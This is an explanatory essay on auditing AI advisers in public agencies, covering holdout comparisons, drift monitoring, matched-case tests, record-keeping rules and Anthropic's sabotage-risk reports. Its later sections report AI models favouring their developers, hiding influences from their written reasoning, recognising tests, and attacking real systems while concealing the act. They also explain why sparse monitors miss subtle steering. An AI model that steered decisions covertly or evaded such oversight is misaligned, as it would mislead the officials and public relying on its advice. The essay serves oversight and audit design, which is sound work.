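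Zhou and colleagues tried this at a hospital system in San Francisco, using clinical notes that an AI had drafted and doctors had edited, from the 60 days before and after a known update to the AI. The adaptive methods detected the update substantially faster than methods with a fixed measure. The questions showed that doctors needed to restructure the drafts or cut unnecessary material less often after the update, which agreed with what the doctors reported. Zhou and colleagues caution that such a question may pick up something that only accompanies the real cause, so experts still have to interpret an alarm.

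The changes in these experiments were easier to detect than a three-point lean. In a test with restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned the ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. Thirty earlier items were enough to represent normal conditions. At the grants agency, an approval rate based on 30 cases would have a standard error of nine points, three times the lean the agency was looking for.

### Looking for many beneficiaries at once

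So far the agency has looked for a general lean toward approval. It may also want to know whether the AI favours particular groups. With 20 regions and ten kinds of project, there are 200 groups it might favour, such as libraries in the north or sports clubs on the coast.

Testing each group at the usual 5% level would produce about ten false alarms even if the AI favoured nobody. To keep the risk of a single false alarm at 5%, the agency can divide the 5% by 200 and allow each test only 0.025%. This is the *Bonferroni correction*. It raises the required z-value, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error, from 1.96 to about 3.66. For an 80% chance of finding a given lean, the necessary sample grows by a factor of

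((3.66 + 0.84) / (1.96 + 0.84))² ≈ 2.6.

If the baseline is known to be 50%, detecting a three-percentage-point lean toward one suspected beneficiary takes about 2,180 applications. Detecting the same lean in a search through 200 candidates takes about 5,600 applications per candidate.

The agency has far fewer. If the groups are equally large, each sends in 50 applications a year, and the corrected test would usually detect a lean only if it were 32 points or more. If the AI recommended 70% of the applications from northern libraries instead of 50%, which is ten extra grants on 50 applications, the test would probably miss it. Even without the correction, the smallest lean the test would usually detect is 20 points.

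The Imperial team that studied GPs took a less strict approach. It estimated both the *false discovery rate*, which is the share of alarms that are wrong, and the share of real problems the chart would detect. An agency able to investigate 12 alarms to find one real problem can set a lower threshold. It could follow up each alarm with a matched-case test, which needs far fewer files once there is a specific beneficiary to test for.

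The agency could also reduce the number of candidates. It might start with the AI's developer, the contractor and their main customers, and examine the other groups only in a second round, using new data. This approach can still miss a beneficiary that cuts across the categories, such as a group of applicants who share a consultant.

### How much can stay below the threshold

A larger stream of recommendations makes smaller leans visible, but only slowly. If the agency knows that the baseline is exactly 50%, the shift it has an 80% chance of detecting among N recommendations is

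(1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.25 / N) ≈ 1.4 / √N.

For 10,000 recommendations this is 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. Multiplying by N gives the number of decisions that a lean of this size would change if officers followed every recommendation, which is 1.4 × √N:

| Recommendations | Detectable shift | Decisions changed by a shift of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 140 |
| 100,000 | 0.44 points | 440 |
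| 1,000,000 | 0.14 points | 1,400 |

With a hundred times as many recommendations, the smallest detectable shift is ten times smaller, but the number of decisions that can change without the test usually detecting it is ten times larger. A national benefits office that handles a million cases has far more data than the grants agency, but an undetected bias there could still affect more people. Whether 1,400 decisions in a million matter depends on what they are, and they may matter a good deal if they all favour one company.

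No real baseline is exact, and this raises the limit considerably. Suppose the 50% comes from 2,420 held-out cases, the number that a 10% holdout needs to find a three-point lean. However many recommendations the agency then monitors, its detectable shift cannot fall below

1.4 / √2,420 ≈ 2.8 points.

In a stream of a million recommendations, that is about 28,000 decisions. A larger office therefore needs a larger holdout to benefit from its size.

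The absence of an alarm also doesn't prove that the AI is neutral. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes audits that test two opposite claims, one that the system has no failures of a given kind and one that the auditor will find some. An audit can then end with a pass, a failure or no conclusion. The grants agency could run one test of whether the lean exceeds two points and another of whether it is smaller. If the data support neither claim, the agency should report that it doesn't know.

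### A lean that was there from the first day

Suppose the agency never ran a holdout and uses the AI's first year to calculate expected approvals. The AI recommended 53% then and recommends 53% now, so the agency finds

53 − 53 = 0 points.

The CUSUM will stay near zero while the lean stays the same, and its few alarms will be false. An agency that only wants to know whether an update has changed the AI might accept this. But the chart could easily make people think someone has checked the AI for leans, when it only tests whether the recommendations are as generous as they used to be.

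*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for regulators who have approved one version of a model and want to know whether its behaviour has since changed. The regulator keeps the approved version, gives both versions the same prompts, scores their answers, and bets on differences between the scores. The researchers removed the safety training from three small models and measured how toxic the answers became. With 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of one model, and it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

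An agency that still has the version it first adopted could run this test after every update. But if that version already favoured polished prose and the new one favours it to the same degree, the test won't detect the bias.

A slow lean can escape detection in a similar way if the agency keeps updating its baseline. Suppose the agency compares each year with the year before, and the share of applications the AI recommends approving rises by one percentage point a year. With 10,000 recommendations a year, the smallest detectable shift between two years is about two points, so most of the annual comparisons will miss the change. After five years, the share will be five points higher. The agency can avoid this by also comparing each year with the original baseline. It would then have to explain why the two comparisons disagree, since applications and budgets will also have changed.

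### Pooling records across institutions

Several agencies together can detect a smaller lean than any one could alone. With a known baseline of 50%, detecting a one-point lean takes about 19,600 recommendations, which is two years' worth at the grants agency. Twenty such agencies would collect that many in about five weeks.

Pooling helps even more with baselines, which are the hardest data to collect. With a 5% holdout at one agency, the smallest detectable shift after a year is 6.4 points, too large to be much use. If 20 agencies each held out 5%, they would have 10,000 unassisted decisions between them, and the detectable shift would fall to 1.4 points. Pooling would also make it easier to look for particular beneficiaries. The northern libraries' 50 applications might become 1,000 across the 20 agencies, and the detectable shift in the search through 200 groups would fall from 32 points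 to about seven.

English hospitals already pool their records in this way. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a system at Imperial College that has run CUSUM charts on hospital deaths since 2007. It covers 122 diagnoses and procedures at every non-specialist acute trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) in the country. Each month, staff assess the alarms individually and send them to the trusts concerned. Soon after it began, the system was critical in triggering the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care.

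The hospital system depends on administrative records that the trusts collect routinely. *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, a companion article, describes the system's coverage of all acute public hospitals as its main strength. Institutions that use AI advice have no comparable common record. They would have to agree on how to code direction and beneficiary, and log the model, its version and its standing instructions for every case. They would also have to share information about applicants, which privacy law may restrict, and about suppliers, who may object. The US standards institute NIST recently held workshops with people who monitor AI systems in use. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, so institutions probably won't have a shared format soon.

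Pooling can also hide a lean. If the AI makes ten agencies three points more generous and ten others three points stricter, the combined rate doesn't change. Each agency should therefore keep its own chart as well as the pooled one, and the agencies should add a chart for each model and version.

An agency that has not yet adopted the AI would be especially valuable to the pool if its applicants and criteria are similar enough, because its officers can serve as a comparison group, as the other local doctors did in the Shipman calculations. The agencies therefore also have a reason to start pooling records before the last of them adopts the AI.

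## Deciding what a measured difference shows

When one of the agency's tests shows a difference too large to be chance, the auditor has to work out what caused it, because the agency should welcome some causes, fix others and report a few to the police. The four kinds of test measure different things, so a cause that explains one test's result may be incompatible with another's.

### Eight explanations for a difference

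The AI may use evidence better than officers do, as when it finds the letter on page 47 of the library's file. The case mix may have changed. Officers may also be prompting the system toward their own views, for example by asking for the best argument for funding a project they already like. Even without such a request, a model may agree with its user, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. An officer's note that a project "looks promising" could tilt the advice.

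The supplier may have updated the model, or the model may have had an unintended bias from the start. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) describes models that tend to recommend well-known companies to investors, and attributes this to their training data. The remaining possibilities are that somebody planted a preference in the model or that the model has an aim of its own.

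| Explanation | Other models, same files | One fact changed | Cases decided without the AI | Monitoring over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of evidence | Equally able models agree | Irrelevant facts have no effect | A gap, mostly where officers missed something | A change when the AI arrives |
| Changed case mix | No gap | No effect | No gap if chance assigns the cases | A change that disappears after adjustment |
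| Staff prompting | No gap if all models get one neutral question | Rewording the request changes the advice | A gap that differs between officers | Differences between officers |
| Agreement with users | No gap if no model sees officers' notes | Reversing an officer's note changes the advice | Officers' own leanings become stronger | Advice that follows each officer's habits |
| Model update | The stored old version differs from the new one | The effect differs between versions | The gap changes after the update | A jump on the date of the update |
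| Unintended lean | Others may share it | An effect if the auditor changes the right fact | A gap, broad or narrow | Steady from the first day |
| Planted preference | Others probably lack it | An effect if the auditor guesses the beneficiary or trigger | A gap for the beneficiary | A cluster around the beneficiary |
| The model's own aim | Others may lack or share it | An effect that may vanish if the model suspects a test | A gap where the model has something to gain | Possibly irregular |

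The patterns in the table are typical ones, and several causes can operate at once. The table is more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming one. None of its tests cleanly separates an unintended lean, a planted preference and an aim of the model's own.

### A three-point gap and a favoured vendor

The following figures are invented and replace those in the earlier examples. Over 29 months, the agency has held out 10% of its applications. It has also given 2,000 files to model B, which comes from another developer. Both models got the same neutral question and no notes from officers. Before looking at any data, the auditor named one group to check separately: applicants with links to the vendor that developed the AI.

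| Comparison | Approval rates | Difference | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications, with and without the AI | 53% of 21,780 and 50% of 2,420 | +3.0 points | +0.9 to +5.1 |
| The agency's model and model B | 53.0% and 52.5% of the same 2,000 | +0.5 points | −0.9 to +1.9 |
| Vendor-linked applicants, with and without the AI | 70% of 900 and 50% of 100 | +20 points | +10 to +30 |

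Favouritism toward the vendor does not seem to explain the whole difference. The 20-point gap among the 900 applications linked to the vendor amounts to 180 extra approvals, and the three-point gap among all 21,780 applications amounts to about 650, so more than 70% of the extra approvals went to applicants with no link to the vendor. Their approval rate was 52.3% with the AI and 50% without it, a gap of 2.3 points with a margin of error of 2.1. The auditor therefore has two gaps to explain, and they may have different causes.

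A change in case mix can't explain either gap, because applications were assigned to the holdout at random and nobody moved the difficult ones out. The way staff prompted the model and its tendency to agree with users are also unlikely to be the main causes of the general gap, because the agency's model recommended 53% of the 2,000 files even when it received a neutral question and no notes. A model update didn't cause the gap either, since the first version, which the agency kept, recommends almost the same share of those files.

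The auditor first runs a matched-case test on the vendor-linked applicants, replacing the vendor's name in all 1,000 of their applications with that of a company of similar size and reputation. The AI recommends 190 of them only under the vendor's name and 30 only under the other name, a difference of 16 points with a margin of error of 2.7. The name therefore accounts for most of the 20-point gap. Better use of evidence could explain the other four points, but they are well within the uncertainty of the original estimate.

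A model might still favour its vendor because the vendor is famous, in which case other companies' models should favour that vendor too. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tests for this using programming tasks that could be done with any of several companies' online services. It compares ten models whose developers had ties to one of those companies with three control models that had no such ties. In one task, every model wrote code for Google's messaging service except Amazon's models, which chose Amazon's. Google's models therefore showed no unusual preference for their own company in that task, but Amazon's did. Across 20 kinds of task, six of the ten models chose their own company's services significantly more often than the controls did, by up to 18.8 percentage points.

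The auditor follows their example and gives the same 1,000 pairs of files to model B and a third model, C. Replacing the vendor's name shifts these models' recommendations by only two points, so about 14 of the 16 points are specific to the agency's system. When she removes the contractor's standing instructions from that system, the shift falls only from 16 points to 15, so the preference must come largely from the vendor's own model or the software the vendor supplies with it.

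The general gap of 2.3 points needs a different test. It could come from better use of evidence or from a lean that the models share, and model B's similar approval rate fits both. The agency has the AI's stored recommendations for the 2,320 held-out applications without a vendor link. The AI would have approved 260 that officers refused, and refused 207 that officers approved. Two reviewers read these 467 files without knowing which answer came from the AI, and look for a decisive fact that the officer missed. They find one in 80 of the 260 files and in 65 of the 207. That leaves

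(260 − 80) − (207 − 65) = 38 files,

or 1.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.5. Better use of evidence explains some of the gap, and a shared lean toward approval may explain the rest. The remaining difference is barely distinguishable from zero, and the result would change if the reviewers had a looser idea of what counts as decisive.

The auditor can now report that the system favours the vendor's partners because of their name and may also be slightly generous to everyone, but she can't report that anyone intended either effect.

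### Why intent usually stays unproven

The vendor might have trained its model on a lot of its own marketing material without thinking about the consequences. A preference that someone planted deliberately, or an aim of the model's own, would produce the same 190 and 30 changed recommendations.

An auditor cannot rely on a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, to reveal its motive. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) show this in *Value Leakage*. They asked models how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good or a bad cause depending on the estimate. In one run, the good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was below 40 million. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model began with 54 million and revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while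 stating that it was ignoring the bet. A Qwen model in a similar position wrote openly that it should aim for the number that helped the good cause.

They also found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI. Here too, the model mostly failed to disclose the influence. GPT models showed no such bias toward OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

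Even Betley and colleagues, who write of models' "values", partly infer those values from the behaviour they are trying to explain. They warn that this can lead to mistaken attributions, and they don't assume that a model which supports its developer in one situation will do so in another. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. This makes favouritism toward a developer more plausible in general, but word associations are weak evidence that a model is planning to favour its developer.

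A grants agency's files don't contain the evidence needed to show that someone planted a preference in the model or that the model has an aim of its own. Proof of a planted preference would probably have to come from the vendor's training records, its internal messages or an employee. An aim of the model's own would be harder still to establish, because the auditor would want to see the model pursue the same end in very different tasks and find new ways to do so when someone blocked the old ones.

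### What a null result rules out

Suppose instead that the agency had run its 10% holdout for a single year, and that officers had approved 50.5% of 9,000 applications with the AI and 50% of 1,000 without it. The difference is 0.5 percentage points with a margin of error of 3.3 points, so it isn't statistically significant. It would be true but uninformative for the agency to announce that it had found no evidence of steering, because the data are compatible with any effect from −2.8 to +3.8 points.

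It would be more useful to report that the AI probably raises approvals by no more than 3.8 points, or 380 grants in 10,000 applications, and lowers them by no more than 2.8. Readers could then see that the test hasn't ruled out a three-point increase. To rule out shifts larger than one point, the agency would need about 19,200 applications in each group, even if the measured difference were zero. Collecting that many would take nearly four years with half of all applications held out. Before it sees the result, the agency should decide how large a shift it could tolerate.

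A matched-case test can rule out much smaller effects, but only for the fact the auditor changed. In the earlier comparison of companies C and B, the difference was −0.1 points with a margin of 1.5, so a preference for either company larger than about 1.6 points is unlikely. This result does not show whether the model favors or disfavors a company D. Betley and colleagues point out that a model that treats two outcomes alike may be keeping its preferences out of its answers, or may have no preference between those two outcomes.

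An average can also hide opposite effects, as it did in the bail trial. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) tested whether four models grading plans for defending computer networks gave higher scores to plans labelled with their own name. The researchers swapped the labels without changing the plans, so that ChatGPT's plan appeared as Claude's, for example. The average and median changes in score were both 0.0, and the researchers concluded that self-preference may not exist among these graders. But the pooled average would also be zero if one model raised scores for its own name and another lowered them by the same amount. The agency should therefore report the largest shift compatible with the data for each group it cares about, as well as for all applications together.

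A null result applies only to the model version that the agency tested. Contamination of the holdout could also produce one.

### The records an audit needs

The auditor in the example could rule out an update only because the agency had kept the first version of the model. She could also remove the contractor's instructions because she had their exact wording. For every application, the agency needs to store:

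- the model and its version, along with settings that affect its answers
- the standing instructions and everything the officer typed
- the documents the system retrieved, and those it ranked just below them
- each draft of the summary and recommendation, including the officer's edits
- the final decision, who made it, when, and the reasons

The lower-ranked documents matter because bias can come from what the officer never saw, such as the note about the library's late accounts. Drafts show whether an officer kept asking for new summaries until she got one she liked. The agency should also record whether each application was in the holdout, and store these logs where neither the vendor nor the officers can alter them.

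### What US rules ask for

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, an April 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), tells US federal agencies how to buy AI and contains most of what an auditor would need for testing. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for instance every three or six months. For independent evaluations, the agency must use its own test data, which should resemble real cases as closely as possible and be hidden from the vendor. The vendor must provide the necessary access and time. OMB also encourages agencies to require a return to an earlier version if a new one performs worse, and suggests asking for notice before the vendor adds new features.

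OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025), which deals specifically with language models, requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to send feedback, and a summary document about the model, system or data. None of these would reveal whether the model favours the vendor's partners. Agencies may also ask for the model's standing instructions, the results of the vendor's bias tests and any changes a reseller has made, but they don't have to. They should avoid demanding the model's internal parameters where practicable. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

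Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the December memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and doesn't repeat the April memo's requirement for independent evaluation. But the December memo complements the April one, so the earlier testing terms should still apply to new contracts. Her concern about old contracts is harder to answer, because agencies must add the December terms to them only "to the extent practicable".

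Agencies also have trouble using such powers. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), auditors interviewed officials at five agencies and examined 13 purchases in depth. Officials at all five found it hard to choose methods for testing AI before and after a purchase, and all five agencies lacked experts such as data scientists. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to buy an AI tool that helps draft disaster plans, because a new contract would have taken too long. The agency then couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award. The contracts GAO examined predate the April memo, so they show how difficult testing was without these rules but not whether the rules work.

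GAO also found that four of the agencies weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, such as which testing terms had worked. The four agencies agreed to start collecting them.

### How Canada's rules compare

Canada's rules cover more of the grants agency's AI use than the US category of high-impact AI does, because the US category includes only output that is the main basis for a decision. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Canada's rules cover a system that gives an officer a summary or recommendation, even if the officer makes the final decision. But the directive concerns decisions about particular people and businesses, so a department that uses AI to prepare a new policy isn't required to follow it, though it can do so voluntarily.

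The pre-June 2025 text of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to obtain and keep every released version of vendor software used for automated decisions, and to retain the right to test it and bring in outside auditors. The government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments also document when people override the system. According to the government's *Progress on AI in government*, the 2025 amendments strengthened testing and monitoring.

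| Record | The two OMB memos | Canada's directive before June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Notice of new features and return to an old version, both optional | Department keeps every released version |
| Standing instructions and prompts | Vendor's instructions, optional | No specific rule |
| Retrieved documents | A feature that cites sources, optional | Data the system uses must be traceable |
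| Drafts | No specific rule | Data the system generates must be traceable |
| Final decision | No specific rule | Department documents the system's decisions |

General laws on government records may fill some of these gaps. A requirement to keep every version would be hard to meet, since a vendor that rents out a model over the internet is unlikely to hand over a copy. A department could instead have the vendor promise to keep old versions running for several years.

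Canada's guide has a loophole for small shifts in advice. It counts retraining a model as a significant modification only if the retraining significantly affects the system's analytical capabilities. An update that made the advice three points more generous might not qualify, and the department would have to test for the change to know it had happened.

### Who should run the audit

The vendor knows the model best, but it has an interest in the result and could adjust the model to pass a test it has seen. The grants agency's managers chose the system and may not want to admit that it was a mistake. The agency's officers know what a good application looks like, but the AI's advice may already have influenced their judgement. An outside auditor has none of these conflicts but may not understand why a late set of accounts matters.

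Dividing the work is probably best. A government audit office or an evaluation unit that doesn't report to the grants programme would choose the tests, draw the cases and keep the altered files secret. Officers would review individual files without knowing which answers came from the AI, and the vendor would provide access and answer technical questions. Since experts are scarce, several agencies could share one unit. An outside statistician should be able to repeat the calculations from the stored records.

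Canada already requires an expert review of systems above the lowest impact level, but the department has to complete it before launch. At that point there are no decisions to compare, so the review can't replace a later audit.

### Matching the response to the evidence

An agency doesn't need to prove intent before it acts. It should weigh the strength of the evidence against the burden of the remedy, because a change that is easy to make and reverse is reasonable even on weak evidence.

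| Evidence | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| A single alarm or significant result | Preserve the records and repeat the test on new cases |
| A repeated gap with an unclear cause | Tell the people responsible, enlarge the holdout, and have officers answer before they see the advice in close cases |
| A matched-case test that shows an irrelevant fact changes the advice | Hide that fact from the AI or take those cases away from it, demand a repair, and review affected decisions |
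| Documents showing that somebody caused the lean deliberately | Suspend the system, consider ending the contract, and refer the matter to investigators |

In the worked example, the agency has strong evidence that the vendor's name affects the AI's advice and weaker evidence that the AI is generous in general. It can replace company names with neutral labels before the AI reads a file, then use the holdout to check whether the 20-point gap closes. Returning to the model's first version would help only if that version passed the name test, which the auditor hasn't yet run on it. For the smaller general gap, the agency should keep collecting held-out decisions and have a committee decide whether the agency wants to be that generous.

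Telling the AI to be fair might also help. When Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers labelled with the names of different models, telling them to rate fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. An agency that tries this should repeat the matched-case test afterwards.

Contract remedies are less certain. OMB's December memo supports ending a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, but its principles concern truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Under them, developers should not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments", and a preference for the vendor's business partners may be neither intentional nor ideological. The agency would be safer adding its own contract term based on something it can measure. For example, the contract could require that replacing the vendor's name with a competitor's change the share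 of recommended approvals by no more than two percentage points.

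## What to rely on when the decisions cannot be tested

The tests described so far need many similar cases. But a country rarely goes to war, a company might buy a large rival once in a decade, and a ministry sets one budget a year. An AI system that steered only such decisions could do far more harm than one that swayed 300 grant decisions, and still not change any rate that an auditor monitors.

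### Decisions too rare to count

Every few years, the grants agency rewrites the criteria its officers apply, and the AI prepares the papers for this too. Suppose the AI gives neutral advice on all 10,000 applications but slants its summary of the evidence on criteria, and the agency adopts a rule that favours projects with new software. Officers will then approve more software projects whether or not they see the AI's advice. A comparison with the holdout would show no difference, because its officers follow the same new rule, which shifts the baseline too.

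The agency could try to test its big decisions separately. Suppose it somehow knew that, without the AI, it would choose the option that suits the vendor half the time. Even if the AI always got that option chosen, the agency would need five decisions to reach the usual 5% threshold, because four in a row would happen by chance one time in 16. If the AI raised the chance from 50% to 80%, the agency would need about 20 decisions to have a good chance of noticing. It would need 72 if it had to measure the baseline by making half of them without the AI, which would take 36 years at two decisions a year. Other institutions' records wouldn't help much, because a merger, a budget and a war have no common direction in which to count the outcomes.

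A matched-case test still works on a single file. The agency can run the criteria paper through the model 500 times with the vendor's name in it and 500 times with a competitor's. That could expose favouritism toward the vendor, although a model could easily identify a dramatic file, such as a plan for war, as a test.

### The case for relying on evidence about the model

An institution that can't learn much from its decisions can still examine whether its AI adviser would be likely to steer them. The model that briefs a minister once a year may also answer millions of ordinary questions. Its developer can test it on thousands of invented crises, read its reasoning and monitor how it behaves in daily use. These checks don't require knowing what the minister would have decided without the model's advice.

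In February 2026, Anthropic argued that a model would have to act often to succeed at sabotaging decisions in major governments. It rated the model's lack of *propensity* (any tendency to attempt such sabotage) as a strong mitigating factor, the limited role that governments give AI as a moderate one, and monitoring as a weak one, because monitoring covers so little outside use. It still expected the people operating the model to have a fairly good chance of noticing sabotage, either from the model's visible reasoning or from "clumsy or inexplicable recommendations".

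Anthropic had several reasons to think that Claude Opus 4.6 lacked the propensity. Its tests included simulated opportunities for sabotage and found no dangerous goal that the model pursued consistently. Anthropic had not trained the model on examples of government decision sabotage, so the model hadn't simply learned to pass the test for that behavior. Earlier models had been widely used without warning signs. When Anthropic's researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, they needed heavy-handed methods, and then further intensive training to stop it from readily confessing.

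Frequent action also gives the defender more chances. Suppose a model needs 300 acts of sabotage and each has a 1% chance of detection. The chance that somebody catches at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Anthropic says that detecting a handful of unambiguous attempts could lead it to remove the model from key uses, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. On this view, defenders can stop the model even if they miss almost every attempt.

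The chance of catching one falls to about 3% if there are three acts instead of 300. A few well-placed omissions might determine a single budget or declaration of war. In fairness to Anthropic, the papers for such a decision usually pass through many drafts and several advisers, so steering even one could require many acts.

There is also less evidence about governments than about Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic expected Opus 4.6 to behave the same way in government, based on "a few very lightweight assessments". It had assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 more fully, but ran only automated behavioural tests on Claude Gov, a variant of that model for US national security customers.

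Anthropic also lists conditions that its assessment depends on, including that no major government relies heavily on a Claude model in a way that lets the model heavily influence high-stakes decisions. The company would reconsider its assessment if it gained credible evidence that any language model had such a role in a major government that uses Claude. Nobody counts the decisions that language models influence, so it's unclear who would notice if this condition stopped holding.

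### How the ratings changed

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published the company's first assessment of this kind as practice for later ones. In that pilot, Anthropic (2025) listed decision sabotage within major governments as the last of nine pathways to catastrophe. Three more assessments have followed:

| Assessment | Government decisions | Overall rating of misalignment risk |
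|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One of nine pathways | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | One of eight pathways | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Left out | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | One of eight pathways | Low |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, which only a small set of outside customers could use, so it left out the risk pathways that depend on outside use. Anthropic restored those pathways in August, when the relevant models were Mythos 5 and a more capable model, "Model 2", that it kept internal.

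The August rise had more to do with cybersecurity than with governments. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, traces the change mainly to a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with the usual safeguards off and internet access on. In ten runs, a model took action against real targets, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

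Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's separate claims still pointed to a risk rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. He agrees with the higher rating and doubts several of the claims. Anthropic now argues that catastrophic harm is less likely from outside use than from use inside the company, but only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if a model attempts it. It considers most harm from inside use likely to be mitigated.

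METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed both the 2025 pilot and the August assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the later review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. They could therefore check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence but could not collect their own. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept its conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced wider access for independent evaluators.

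METR has also had more direct access. According to the security blog, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of its models and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Neither exercise covered how a ministry uses the model's summaries.

### Attempts that look like ordinary advice

The argument that catching a few attempts is enough holds only if people can tell an attempt from ordinary work. In the UK test, one model hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to make it look as if somebody else had approved the change. Anyone who reads the log of that test can see that something is wrong. But a summary of the library's application that omits the note about its late accounts still looks competent to the official reading it.

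Suppose the agency's reviewers flag 1% of ordinary recommendations as odd, or 100 of 10,000 in a year without steering. If the AI steers 300 of the 10,000 and the reviewers are three times as likely to flag those, they flag nine of the 300 and 97 of the rest, for a total of 106. The total would vary by about 20 either way by chance, so the agency couldn't distinguish the six extra flags from ordinary variation. Examining the nine individually wouldn't help either, because each has the kind of innocent explanation that is usually right. The 95% chance of detection calculated earlier doesn't apply here, because it assumed that flagging a single steered recommendation would be enough to establish steering.

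Anthropic's expectation that its models would be clumsy is also becoming less reliable. Its February assessment found that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when researchers told it to. The company called this concerning, but not enough to overturn its conclusions.

A more basic problem is that Anthropic's April assessment excluded "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse by people from the risk it rated. A low rating therefore gives little assurance that advice isn't being skewed by a model's preference for polished prose or a contractor's careless instruction. Anthropic does describe one way an unplanned bias could arise, which it calls *proxy misalignment*. Each training example looks harmless, but the collection is unbalanced, and the model generalises from the imbalance. Anthropic says that nobody could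 detect this by checking the later training data. It considers the problem less severe because it sees no reason to expect the resulting behaviour to be strategic or consistent across contexts. That may be a fair judgement about catastrophic risk, but a model could still approve 300 extra grants without acting strategically.

### Whether steering would leave traces

A defender of Anthropic's argument could answer that a model leaves evidence outside its recommendations too. To steer a government over months, it would have to identify opportunities, keep track of which way to push and estimate how much would go unnoticed. Current models do much of their difficult thinking in written text, so some of this reasoning should appear there. A preference strong enough to influence many decisions should also show up in at least some tests. Much of the August assessment depends on the related claim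 that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving signs.

The model that disclosed its hidden objective supports this reply, and so do the February tests. They found no case in which Opus 4.6's written reasoning actively misrepresented what it went on to do, though Anthropic said its tools for studying this were limited. This evidence makes it fairly hard to believe that a model of that generation was carrying out an elaborate plot against a ministry.

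It is less informative about a simple, steady preference. In discussing models that deliberately perform badly on safety research, Anthropic conceded that when both the incentive and the best method are obvious, a model might not reason about them at all, which would leave monitors nothing to detect. Leaving one of two true facts out of a summary seems to be such a case, because it takes no planning and the model can do it the same way every time.

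Even when a model writes out its reasoning, that reasoning can mislead. Anthropic examined incidents in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In one, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make the truth more obvious, the model acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still attacked. Anthropic stresses that the models kept to the narrow aim of solving the exercise. An official who relied on the written reasoning alone would have misunderstood what the model was doing.

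One weakness of tests is that models may recognise them. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* also reports a concern from the August assessment that models may understand more about how people oversee them than researchers believe. A model with that understanding could steer decisions only when its work is unmonitored.

Government operators may not see an AI model's full reasoning. According to the security blog, Anthropic by default gives customers a summary of what its models write while thinking, because competitors could use the full text to train copies. An agency that relies on its staff to spot suspicious reasoning should find out whether it receives the full text.

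### Failures that nobody records

Institutions rarely know what share of their failures comes to light, so a small number of known failures doesn't show that few occurred, even though institutions often take reassurance from it.

Anthropic learned of three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites only when it reviewed old evaluation runs, after similar events at OpenAI. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, said the review covered 141,006 runs and complained that the company hadn't fully answered whether there were other incidents. These attacks were overt and much easier to recognise than a slanted summary.

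The security blog notes that the incidents behind the higher rating occurred in a kind of traffic of which Anthropic's monitor checked only 0.2%. If a monitor picks 0.2% of cases at random, its chance of seeing any of three incidents is

1 − 0.998³ ≈ 0.6%.

About 350 incidents would have to occur before such a monitor had an even chance of recording one, so an empty log provides almost no evidence about rare events.

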